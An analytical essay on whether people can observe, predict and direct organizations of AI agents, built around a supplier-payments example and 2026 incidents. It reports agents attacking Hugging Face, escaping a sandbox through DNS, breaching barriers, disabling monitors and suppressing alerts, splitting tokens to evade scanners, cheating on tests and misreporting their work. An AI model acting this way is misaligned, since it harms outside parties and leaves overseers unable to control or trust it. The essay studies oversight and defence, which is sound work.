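| Developer | Add friction at important points, so that the person has to stop and think | The officer must enter the name of the person who confirmed the account before releasing the payment |
| Developer | Design displays that help the person keep or regain an understanding of the situation | A screen shows what has changed since the officer last looked |
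| Employer | Train people to recognize their own fatigue | The officer learns to take a break when approvals become automatic |
| Employer | Rotate people through the job | Two officers take turns checking the agents |
| Employer | Keep people's skills in use | The officer processes some invoices by hand every week |

The case for decline is plausible but not yet well established for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on studies of other technologies, and Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the older experiments on automation mostly tested students. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues also relies on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and the two papers share an author, so they don't independently confirm each other.

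The remedies are easy enough to try before the question is settled, but they all take up people's time. If the officer can make 30 calls a day and each approval now takes longer, the officer will make fewer. Unless the company hires more people, it will check fewer payments, though it will check them better.

### From the first warning to July 20

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13. At 30 seconds an item, reading them all would take about 583 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. To keep up as the agents wrote, almost five people would have had to be reading at all times. Messages in private jargon would probably take longer than 30 seconds each, and the estimate leaves out the agents' transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long.

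However, people could see that something was wrong without reading everything, and people at OpenAI had seen parts of it long before the attack. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Began to leave messages for each other; some reached the internet when they were not supposed to | Around May 26, an internal team observed both |
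| June 27 | Used an improvised board during a test | Responders followed up an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded an internal service, which failed | After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| July 7–8 | Started a new board | The tests had resumed on July 7 |
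| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Had not detected the attack |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in |

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the alert in June. Hugging Face, which could not see any of the agents' reasoning, had cut off their access on July 13.

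This delay happened mainly because people did not recognize the importance of what they had found, not because there were too many messages. In June, a monitoring tool worked, and the people who investigated correctly connected the activity to the agents' message board. But they did not think it serious enough to stop the test, and OpenAI writes that even in early July the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. People already had the important fact, so more complete records would have made little difference.

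Once the attack was under way, people had much less time to notice it. The agents went from running their first commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access across several of its systems in under 13 hours. A weekly or even daily review could easily have missed all of it.

OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning, at any time of day for the most severe alerts. That is fast enough to matter on this timescale, but the half hour starts only when the monitor raises the flag, so it doesn't cover anything the monitor misses. Staff are now also expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which may be the more useful change. In June, they could leave the test running without having ruled out a serious problem.

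### Agents that read other agents' records

A company can record far more about its agents than about its employees. No employer has a transcript of what 700 people did and how they reasoned over several days, and few employees would tolerate one. A company can also have other agents read and summarize the transcripts, so people need not spend 583 hours reading them. On this view, an organization staffed by agents could be easier to observe than an ordinary one, where a manager depends on meetings, memory and what people choose to mention.

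METR's investigation is good evidence for this. Three people spent six days at OpenAI working through about 1,300 very long transcripts, with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol doing most of the reading. They reconstructed who had organized the attack, how the work passed from one agent to another and why agents joined in, which is much more than investigators of a conspiracy among 700 people would usually know after a year. They say the work would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

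The same investigation shows that such summaries depend on nearly complete and mostly true records, which the investigators had, and on competent agents to read them. METR calls its own agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had a second body of text that they could not fully check.

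Agents that summarize what other agents did also have to be impartial. METR found that its agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given the change a harmless description. The agent that summarized the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the summary, it suggested that the summary was too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

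GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it may have shared blind spots with the agents it was analyzing. METR saw no sign that its own agents lied in their analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

Finally, the investigators knew what to look for, because they arrived after the attack with seven agreed questions. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A company that monitors its agents every day has to find problems that nobody has described yet, and pay for the computing itself. OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does with tools for outside customers, and says the computing cost is significant.

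The payments company can also test its summaries with planted errors. It can put a false change of bank account into the records without warning the officer, then check whether the change appears in the officer's summary and whether the officer understands it before four o'clock.

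## Whether people can predict what AI agents will do

The finance officer can learn from an accurate summary what the agents have done so far, but also has to know what they will do next to plan the afternoon's telephone calls. An agent can be easy to predict in one respect and hard in another, so it helps to consider four predictions separately.

| What the officer has to predict | In the supplier payments | How an agent can upset the prediction |
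|---|---|---|
| The result | Suppliers will receive what the company owes them | An invoice that went through last month fails this month |
| The process | The checking agent will compare each account number with the supplier's file | It approves a correct number without opening the file |
| Requests for help | The checking agent will ask about every changed account | It takes a forged letter for a genuine one and asks nobody |
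| Limits | The payment agent will send money only in the four o'clock batch | It pays a supplier at noon to earn a discount |

### Results that repeat

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each pay 80% of invoices correctly. The steady agent always gets eight of the ten kinds of invoice right and always gets the other two wrong. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of getting any invoice right. An officer can learn to process the steady agent's two problem kinds by hand, but has to check everything the erratic agent does.

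Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that distinguishes the steady agent from the erratic one. They run each task several times, find the share of runs that succeed (p), and calculate (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent's average score across its tasks is 1, and the erratic agent's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

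Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks: general office-style assignments and simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy improved a good deal over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Even the newest models often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

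The customer service set had only 26 tasks, and agents built differently around the same models might behave more consistently. But most benchmarks report a single run per task, so a company that chooses agents by published scores cannot tell how consistently an agent behaves.

### What higher reliability costs

A company that insists on dependable results has to give AI agents much shorter tasks, as METR's time horizons show. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. The ratio was similar for an older model, GPT-5, whose horizons tdko, a forum user, gave as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

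METR fits its results to a logistic curve, on which shortening tasks by a given proportion always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. For Mythos Preview, going from 16-hour tasks to three-hour tasks raised the odds from even (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%). If the curve kept its shape, another cut of the same proportion in task length would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94% success, on tasks of about 34 minutes. A further cut would give about 98.5% on tasks of six minutes, and a company that paid 1,000 invoices at that rate would still get about 15 wrong. This is only a rough illustration, since 16 hours is a lower bound and METR's software tasks are unlike paying invoices.

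The horizons are also uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours or more. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the tests or broke the rules of the task, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated its time horizon in three ways.

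| How METR treated the runs with cheating | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The three values conflict because METR had to decide whether to count a run as a success if the model got the correct result by breaking the rules. Excluding those runs avoided the decision but removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which made the interval very wide. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

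METR published its next results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new tests also include work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

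Real work may be less predictable than either kind of test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI to show that the length of task its models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A company would do better to measure an agent's success on the company's own invoices than to infer it from a time horizon.

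### Right answers without the prescribed checks

Companies write standard operating procedures partly so that managers know how employees will do a job. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested whether AI agents follow such procedures. They used a benchmark of procedures human experts had written for work such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. The agents had simulated tools for looking up information and making the required checks.

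Schabert and Peters compared two ways of giving an agent the same procedure. The agent either received all the steps at the start and worked through them alone, or received them one at a time from a server that released each new step after the agent reported what it had done on the last. They ran 15,475 trials in 13 kinds of work with four models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to the much more capable Kimi K2.5.

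In the 90 "know your business" tasks, an agent verifies a business customer. When agents had the whole procedure, they bypassed the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

| Model | Whole procedure: correct answers | Of these, bypassed the checks | One step at a time: correct answers | Of these, bypassed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
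| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters count a run as a bypass if the agent used fewer than half the expected tools. Some of these agents may therefore have made a few of the checks, although Schabert and Peters describe them as using none of the prescribed tools.

Judged only by results, the stepwise method made every model worse, and DeepSeek's correct answers fell by more than half. But the models had done at least some of the checks for nearly all of the correct answers that remained. The checks matter because a company verifies its customers to catch the unusual one who is lying, and an agent that only guesses well about ordinary customers offers little protection against a liar.

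"Know your business" was an extreme case. Across the 12 kinds of work in the main analysis, agents bypassed the procedure and still answered correctly in 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials when they were given the whole procedure, and in 0.2% to 0.3% when they were given one step at a time. With the whole procedure, 76% to 95% of runs used at least half the expected tools, depending on the model, compared with 95% to 99% with one step at a time.

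The agents' exact sequences of tool calls were also somewhat easier to predict when the steps were released one at a time. The three larger models used fewer different sequences than when they were given the whole procedure, and GLM went from six to one for dangerous goods. Ministral followed the procedure more often but still varied the order, and its average rose from 20 different sequences for each kind of work.

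The stepwise method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, mainly because the model had to reread the growing conversation at every step. For Kimi, the cost of a trial rose from about 2 cents to about 4 cents, and the time from about 37 seconds to about 81 seconds. The three larger models were also less accurate overall, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

Most of the losses came in procedures with many branches, where an agent needs to look ahead. In video classification, the share of trials that were correct and followed the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. That share rose by 39.8 points in detecting fake web traffic, where agents given the whole procedure had often failed to follow it. The method therefore suits a fixed sequence, such as reading, checking and paying an invoice, better than an investigation into suspected fraud.

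Because each step leaves a record, the method also makes faults in the procedure easier to find. During a trial run, customer service agents were escalating problems they had already solved. The records showed that the instructions had them consider escalating a case before considering whether it was resolved. Reversing the order recovered most of the accuracy that the stepwise method had lost there.

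It is less certain that the larger models carried out the procedures more completely. When Schabert and Peters required agents to use every expected tool instead of half of them, GLM and Kimi did slightly worse with the stepwise method than without it. They caution that this stricter test is unreliable because the benchmark does not list which tools each task needs. Neither version of the test checks whether an agent used a tool correctly or paid attention to what it returned, so the finance officer would still need to find out whether the checking agent had read the supplier's file after opening it.

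### When an agent will ask for help

The officer has to leave time for the agents' questions and trust that there is no problem when they don't ask any. Both depend on the agents recognizing which of their answers are doubtful.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking agents how confident they were after each task. An agent that is 90% sure about every invoice, and right about 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the officer find the other 10%. It would help only if the agent were less confident when it was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compared how confident agents were when they succeeded and when they failed. They found that recent models are much better calibrated than older ones. The models had generally also become better at telling their successes from their failures in the customer service tasks, but not in the general tasks,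 where some of the newest were worse.

An agent that asks for permission may still act without a real answer. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack outside its task and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked.

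A company can make some requests for help predictable by using a fixed rule, rather than the agent's judgement, to decide when to send them. If software sends every changed account number to the officer, however confident the checking agent is, the officer can estimate the day's calls from the number of changes. The agent then decides only whether to report problems that nobody thought to include in the rule, but those may be the ones the officer most needs to hear about.

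### Limits that hold in one test and fail in another

Help Net Security reports that AISI ran simulations with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets 29.2% of the time, Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally went out of scope when AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what was in scope.

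OpenAI found the opposite order in a test it built after the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorized target. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

Both results may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the tasks chosen and who or what judges the results. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's release, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

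Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, which AISI considers the main limitation of its simulations. A model could behave worse in a test than in real use, if it breaks rules because nothing appears to be at stake, or better, if it follows rules more carefully than usual. But AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, not simulated ones, during one of its own evaluations.

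The payments company can therefore learn from a test in which the payment agent never sends money early, but mainly about the situations tested. It would have better grounds for its prediction if the bank rejected any payment outside the four o'clock batch.

### Behavior that appears only between agents

Even if the officer could predict each agent separately, the group might still behave unexpectedly. Suppose the company has $100,000 in the bank and two of its payment agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough money to pay its $70,000 of invoices and pays them. The company's account is then overdrawn, even though both agents followed their instructions.

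Engineers who connect many computers know this fault well. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that language model agents can also act on stale information or overwrite each other's work, and that these failures are hard to diagnose because they come from the interaction between agents. Computer networks avoid such failures with rules about when each machine may read or change shared data. Similarly, the payments company could require an agent to reserve the money before it schedules a payment.

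That rule helps because the designer foresaw the problem. A designer would find it much harder to anticipate that hundreds of agents will improvise a message board and attack another company together, as OpenAI's did in July. Most tests involve only one agent, so they would be unlikely to reveal this behavior. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges that none of the tasks in its original time horizon study involved other agents.

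A company can test its agents as a group, with the same shared files and about the same number of copies as in real use. This is expensive, and a rare interaction may still not occur during the test. But it gives the designer a chance to find problems, such as an overdraft, before the agents are deployed.

### When the model changes

People get to know an agent the way they get to know a colleague, by working with it. After a few months the officer may know that the intake agent has trouble with handwritten invoices and that the checking agent asks too many questions about foreign suppliers. When the company switches to a new model, much of that knowledge may be wrong.

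New models replace old ones quickly. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December. An officer used to Sol would have had to learn that Astra often asks permission but does not always wait for an answer. The officer would also have had to rely less on Astra's written reasoning, because it is harder to monitor than Sol's.

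Some limits hold only because an agent cannot get past them. AISI tested all three models on the simulated network of a company with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Sol never took control of the network, while the two newer models did so in every run they completed. The test had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so real companies are probably harder to break into. But an employer who had judged a barrier secure based on Sol's behavior would have needed to check again within months.

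Retesting can restore some of the lost knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to real work. The payments company could keep a few hundred old invoices, including the awkward ones, and run each new model on them several times. It could also keep more of the process outside the model. The share of runs that followed the procedure varied by 19 percentage points between Schabert and Peters's four models when the whole procedure was in the instructions, but by only about four points when the server released the steps. With the server releasing the steps, a company that changed models would therefore notice less difference in how often the agent followed the procedure.

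### Roles, training and sanctions

People are unpredictable too. Employees skip checks, overestimate their abilities and exceed their authority. Organizations manage this partly by giving people roles, training them and penalizing them for breaking rules, so the comparison with agents depends on whether these methods also work on agents.

Roles can help people predict what AI agents will do, as they do with human teammates, when software enforces them. A payment agent that can access only the four o'clock batch is more predictable than a clerk who has promised to use only that batch. But many systems create roles such as "planner" or "reviewer" just by describing them in the agent's instructions. People can rely on such a role to predict the agent's behavior only to the extent that the agent has reliably followed instructions in the past.

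A company can't train an AI agent as fully as it can train a clerk. The developer trains the model, and the company can usually add only instructions, examples and tools. A clerk also carries years of experience from one task to the next, while a new model may respond differently to instructions the company refined for the old one. However, a company can test an agent far more thoroughly than a person. For example, it can have the agent process the same 500 invoices five times and measure how often the answers change, which few clerks would agree to do.

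Sanctions are the weakest of the three, since an agent has no job or reputation to protect. Developers can penalize bad behavior during training, but the result may be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt, because OpenAI could detect it. METR writes that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

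People also leave an organization one at a time, so the colleagues who remain can explain the newcomer's work and notice odd behavior. But a new model can replace all 60 intake agents overnight. If the developer still offers the old model, the company can switch a few agents first, send the same invoices to both models, and give the officer time to learn how they differ.

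## Whether people can direct an organization of AI agents

Directability is the ability to influence what the other members of a team do. It takes several forms, and a company may have one of them and lack the rest. Suppose the finance officer learns at two o'clock that a supplier's new bank account belongs to a fraudster. The officer could shut down the payment agent, take that one payment out of the four o'clock batch, or tell the agent that coordinates the others to stop accepting account changes by e-mail. The bank might already block large first payments to new accounts, which also counts as directability.

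| Kind of direction | In the supplier payments | A system with only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The officer shuts down the payment agent | A switch cuts off the agent and leaves its work half done |
| Correcting midway | The officer removes one payment from the batch | The officer can edit any payment, but the agent keeps adding new ones and nobody can turn it off |
| Setting limits in advance | The bank refuses a first payment above $5,000 to a new account | The bank's limit holds even when nobody at the company can reach the agent |
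| Passing a change down the chain | The officer gives the coordinating agent a new rule, and it tells the others | New rules reach every agent overnight, but apply only to the next day's invoices |

For a while, the operator of the grasping script in the robotics competition could abort a bad attempt but not repair it.

Limits set in advance are the easiest to overestimate, because a limit may be a barrier in software or only a sentence in the agent's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that got past both kinds. During a test on a public benchmark, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions to post on the public site GitHub. A software barrier should have prevented this. Earlier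 models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier and found one.

Sometimes nobody tells the agents what the limit is. When agents in an AISI test took action against real organizations, their instructions did not specify how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

### How much happens before an order arrives

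Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, and a person needs 30 minutes to notice a problem, understand it and give an order. The agent will have taken 180 actions by then, and a hundred such agents will have taken 18,000. In general:

actions before the order = number of agents × reaction time / time per action

At the same invented pace, the 1,200 or so agents that METR counted on the message board in July would have taken 216,000.

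The reaction time has several parts, and the longest may come after somebody has noticed the problem. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI was training in an environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times. The last column shows how many actions fit in each interval at a pace of one every ten seconds.

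| Time | Event | Actions since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The model gets its first answer from outside | |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert | 72 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 18 |
| 12:34 | Somebody stops the run by hand | 894 |

About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed, and Teknofilo adds that there was confusion over whether the run should have stopped. A working shutdown, or a clear rule about who had to check that the shutdown had worked, would have saved almost two and a half hours, while faster detection would have saved at most 12 minutes.

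Companies test fire alarms for this reason, and a company that relies on an emergency stop should occasionally test it on agents that are behaving well. The test should also cover the people who operate the stop. OpenAI already had a 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a month earlier, yet the run continued for five times that long.

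### What a person can still undo

Making people faster would not fully solve this. If the officer's reaction time falls from 30 minutes to one minute, a hundred agents still take 600 actions before the officer reacts. If the company then uses ten times as many agents, they take 6,000. People also make worse decisions when they have only a minute to make them.

Changing what those actions can do usually helps more than reacting faster. Suppose one action in a hundred is irreversible, such as sending money, deleting the only copy of a file or writing to a customer. Then 180 of the 18,000 actions cannot be undone. Halving the reaction time reduces that number to 90. If software holds every irreversible action for an hour, a person who reacts within 30 minutes can cancel all 180, and the agents can carry on with the other 17,820 at full speed. The four o'clock batch is a hold of this kind.

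The hold has to be longer than the reaction time, including any time lost to confusion over who should act. A one-hour hold would have been too short on September 20.

Without a hold, OpenAI could not take back what its long-horizon model had posted publicly. The company closed the post quickly, but several people competing on the benchmark had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of them during a test by another company, after finding the post and building on it. The harm was slight because the post contained a useful method for training small language models, but OpenAI could not have recalled a password either. In a separate incident described by TechSpot, an internal model published a researcher's access token in a public repository.

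Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, also has limits. If the company restores last night's supplier file to remove one false account number, it also loses today's genuine changes. If it reverses the agents' actions one by one and a person spends a minute on each, 18,000 actions take 300 hours. An action may also become hard to reverse once other agents rely on it. For example, correcting an account number takes seconds only if the payment agent hasn't used it yet. A company that wants to be able to roll back therefore has to prepare before anything goes wrong, by making frequent copies, recording which later work used each result, and building software that can undo a chain of steps in the right order.

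Outside authorities depend even more on such preparation. A regulator that takes a week to respond would be 60,480 actions behind a single agent at the pace above. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine the European Union's AI Act and conclude that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to monitor agents or intervene when necessary. They argue that the Act rests on the tacit assumption that people can define a system's boundaries when they deploy it and that its risks will then stay fairly stable. Regulators probably have more influence before deployment than during an incident, since they can require a company to demonstrate a working stop and a hold on irreversible actions before it deploys agents.

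Courts may make a similar demand of company directors. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They have a stake in the argument because they propose a legal system for registering agents, but after the events of 2026 it is hard to dispute that such harm is foreseeable.

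### An instruction on its way down

An agent that delegates work has to restate the job for the next agent and can change it by doing so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases inside OpenAI.

In one, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of an existing program. The agent already had an instruction from another agent never to disable the safety monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it changed the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying, and both it and the subagent took that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

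In the other, a researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, not to post anything in Slack while it searched there for employees' feedback. The agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, so the subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person was notified.

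The chain of delegation failed in two opposite ways. Astra passed on a weaker instruction than it had received. Sol's order reached the subagent intact, and the subagent carried it out despite having rightly objected. Making the agents more obedient to each other would not alone have prevented either failure.

Small losses also accumulate. If each handoff preserves a rule 95% of the time, the rule is still intact after four handoffs about 81% of the time, and after ten about 60% of the time. These figures assume that agents lose rules independently, which may be optimistic when they all use the same model.

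The remedy is to have software, rather than the agents, pass on and enforce important rules. The software can attach the officer's original wording to every job, however many agents the job passes through, and refuse work that breaks the rules. OpenAI has moved in this direction. According to Help Net Security, it has changed the automatic reviewer that its coding agents must use so that the reviewer blocks attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to stop any kind of work that isn't shown to be adequately monitored.

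A changed instruction is harder to deliver than an original one, because some agents are already working from the old version and may have started other agents that nobody has listed. The company can deal with this by making permissions expire. If every agent has to renew its permission every ten minutes, and receives the current rules when it does, an agent that the officer cannot find will take at most 60 more actions under the old rules. An agent that cannot renew its permission stops. This system uses some computing power and will occasionally interrupt good work, but the officer can change what all the agents do without having a complete list of them.

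The agents also need to know whose instructions to follow. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude offered steep discounts when employees asked for them, so in a sense it was too easy to direct. Anthropic later tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Adding a "CEO" agent did not settle who could give the shop orders. Blycha and colleagues ask what the chain of command among agents is when several of them conflict, and most companies probably haven't decided.

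### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has had to use the first kind of direction repeatedly, and on a large scale.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What led to it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Internal use of the long-horizon model | It posted publicly against instructions and evaded other controls | OpenAI restored limited access with new safeguards |
| July and August | Research work in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet, and later two weeks of training | The attack on Hugging Face | Work resumed one type at a time |
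| September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | The model that reached an outside chatbot | Work resumed without internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

OpenAI could stop its own work when it chose to. The September pause lasted 11 days, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training. OpenAI did not bring back the model that had reached the chatbot. TechSpot reports that it planned a new training run instead, which suggests that the company found it easier to replace the model than to correct it.

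OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company controlling a model's release but not its conduct. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's milder account, that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user. OpenAI says the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, follows the user's directions more closely when it produces documents and spreadsheets. That is welcome, but a model can format a spreadsheet as asked and still open files it isn't authorized to open.

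These cases show that a company can control an organization of agents as a whole without being able to dependably control each agent. A company can halt all its agents if it has authority over its own computers, even if it doesn't understand what any one agent is doing. But to keep a single agent within its instructions, the company has to get the instruction right, keep it intact through a long task and notice when the agent departs from it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the long-horizon model to remember them better.

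OpenAI's monitor for its long-horizon model suggests that finer control is possible. The monitor follows a whole run and can pause that one session without stopping the others. It looks at sequences of actions because the model had learned to get around checks on single steps. When a scanner blocked the model for using an access token, the model split the token in two and put the pieces back together later. In replays of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One of the cases it judged minor was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine if it had not timed out.

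Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have been less satisfied. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the company for taking the model offline but does not accept that catching each escape attempt can work for long if the models keep making new ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. In November, California sued the company, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

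OpenAI's control over its agents also ended at the edge of its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: agents governed by one organization, which has "unilateral reach over the whole"; agents that several organizations share under agreed rules; and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company's research agents should belong in the first group. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and those organizations could at most shut the agents out of their own systems. OpenAI has since cut its training off from the live internet, which restores its control by limiting where the agents can act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this the responsible approach for now.

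Few other companies could stop as easily. OpenAI says its security work caused great cost and delay, but a training run can wait 11 days. Suppliers who are owed money can't wait that long, and a company that has let its clerks go has nobody to pay the suppliers by hand. The officer will then hesitate to press the stop button on suspicion alone. A company can keep the button usable by making sure that people, or a simpler program, can do the most urgent work for a few days.

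### When agents direct people

Coactive design also calls for machines to direct people by warning them, advising them and assigning them tasks. People need this direction because a person who is 18,000 actions behind the agents cannot know where to look unless something shows them.

OpenAI's safeguards already use software to call on people to act. The session monitor pauses the model and alerts the user, who decides whether it should continue. In the August arrangement, software pages three teams of people and in effect gives them a job and a deadline. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so more of these orders will probably come from AI.

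People may end up working to the agents' plan. If there are 50 changed accounts in a day and the officer has time for only 30 calls, agents that decide the order of the list also decide which 20 accounts nobody checks. Even without intending harm, an agent trained to clear invoices quickly might put the easy calls first. The officer would then spend the afternoon confirming genuine accounts while the fraudulent one stayed at the bottom of the list. The officer would have little influence over the result, despite having made every decision.

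Agents can also direct people by what they leave out. In the Slack case, the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but gave the researcher no reason to ask about the alerts. Unlike a warning, which at least shows people that there is something to decide, a reassuring report can keep them from intervening and from learning that they could have.

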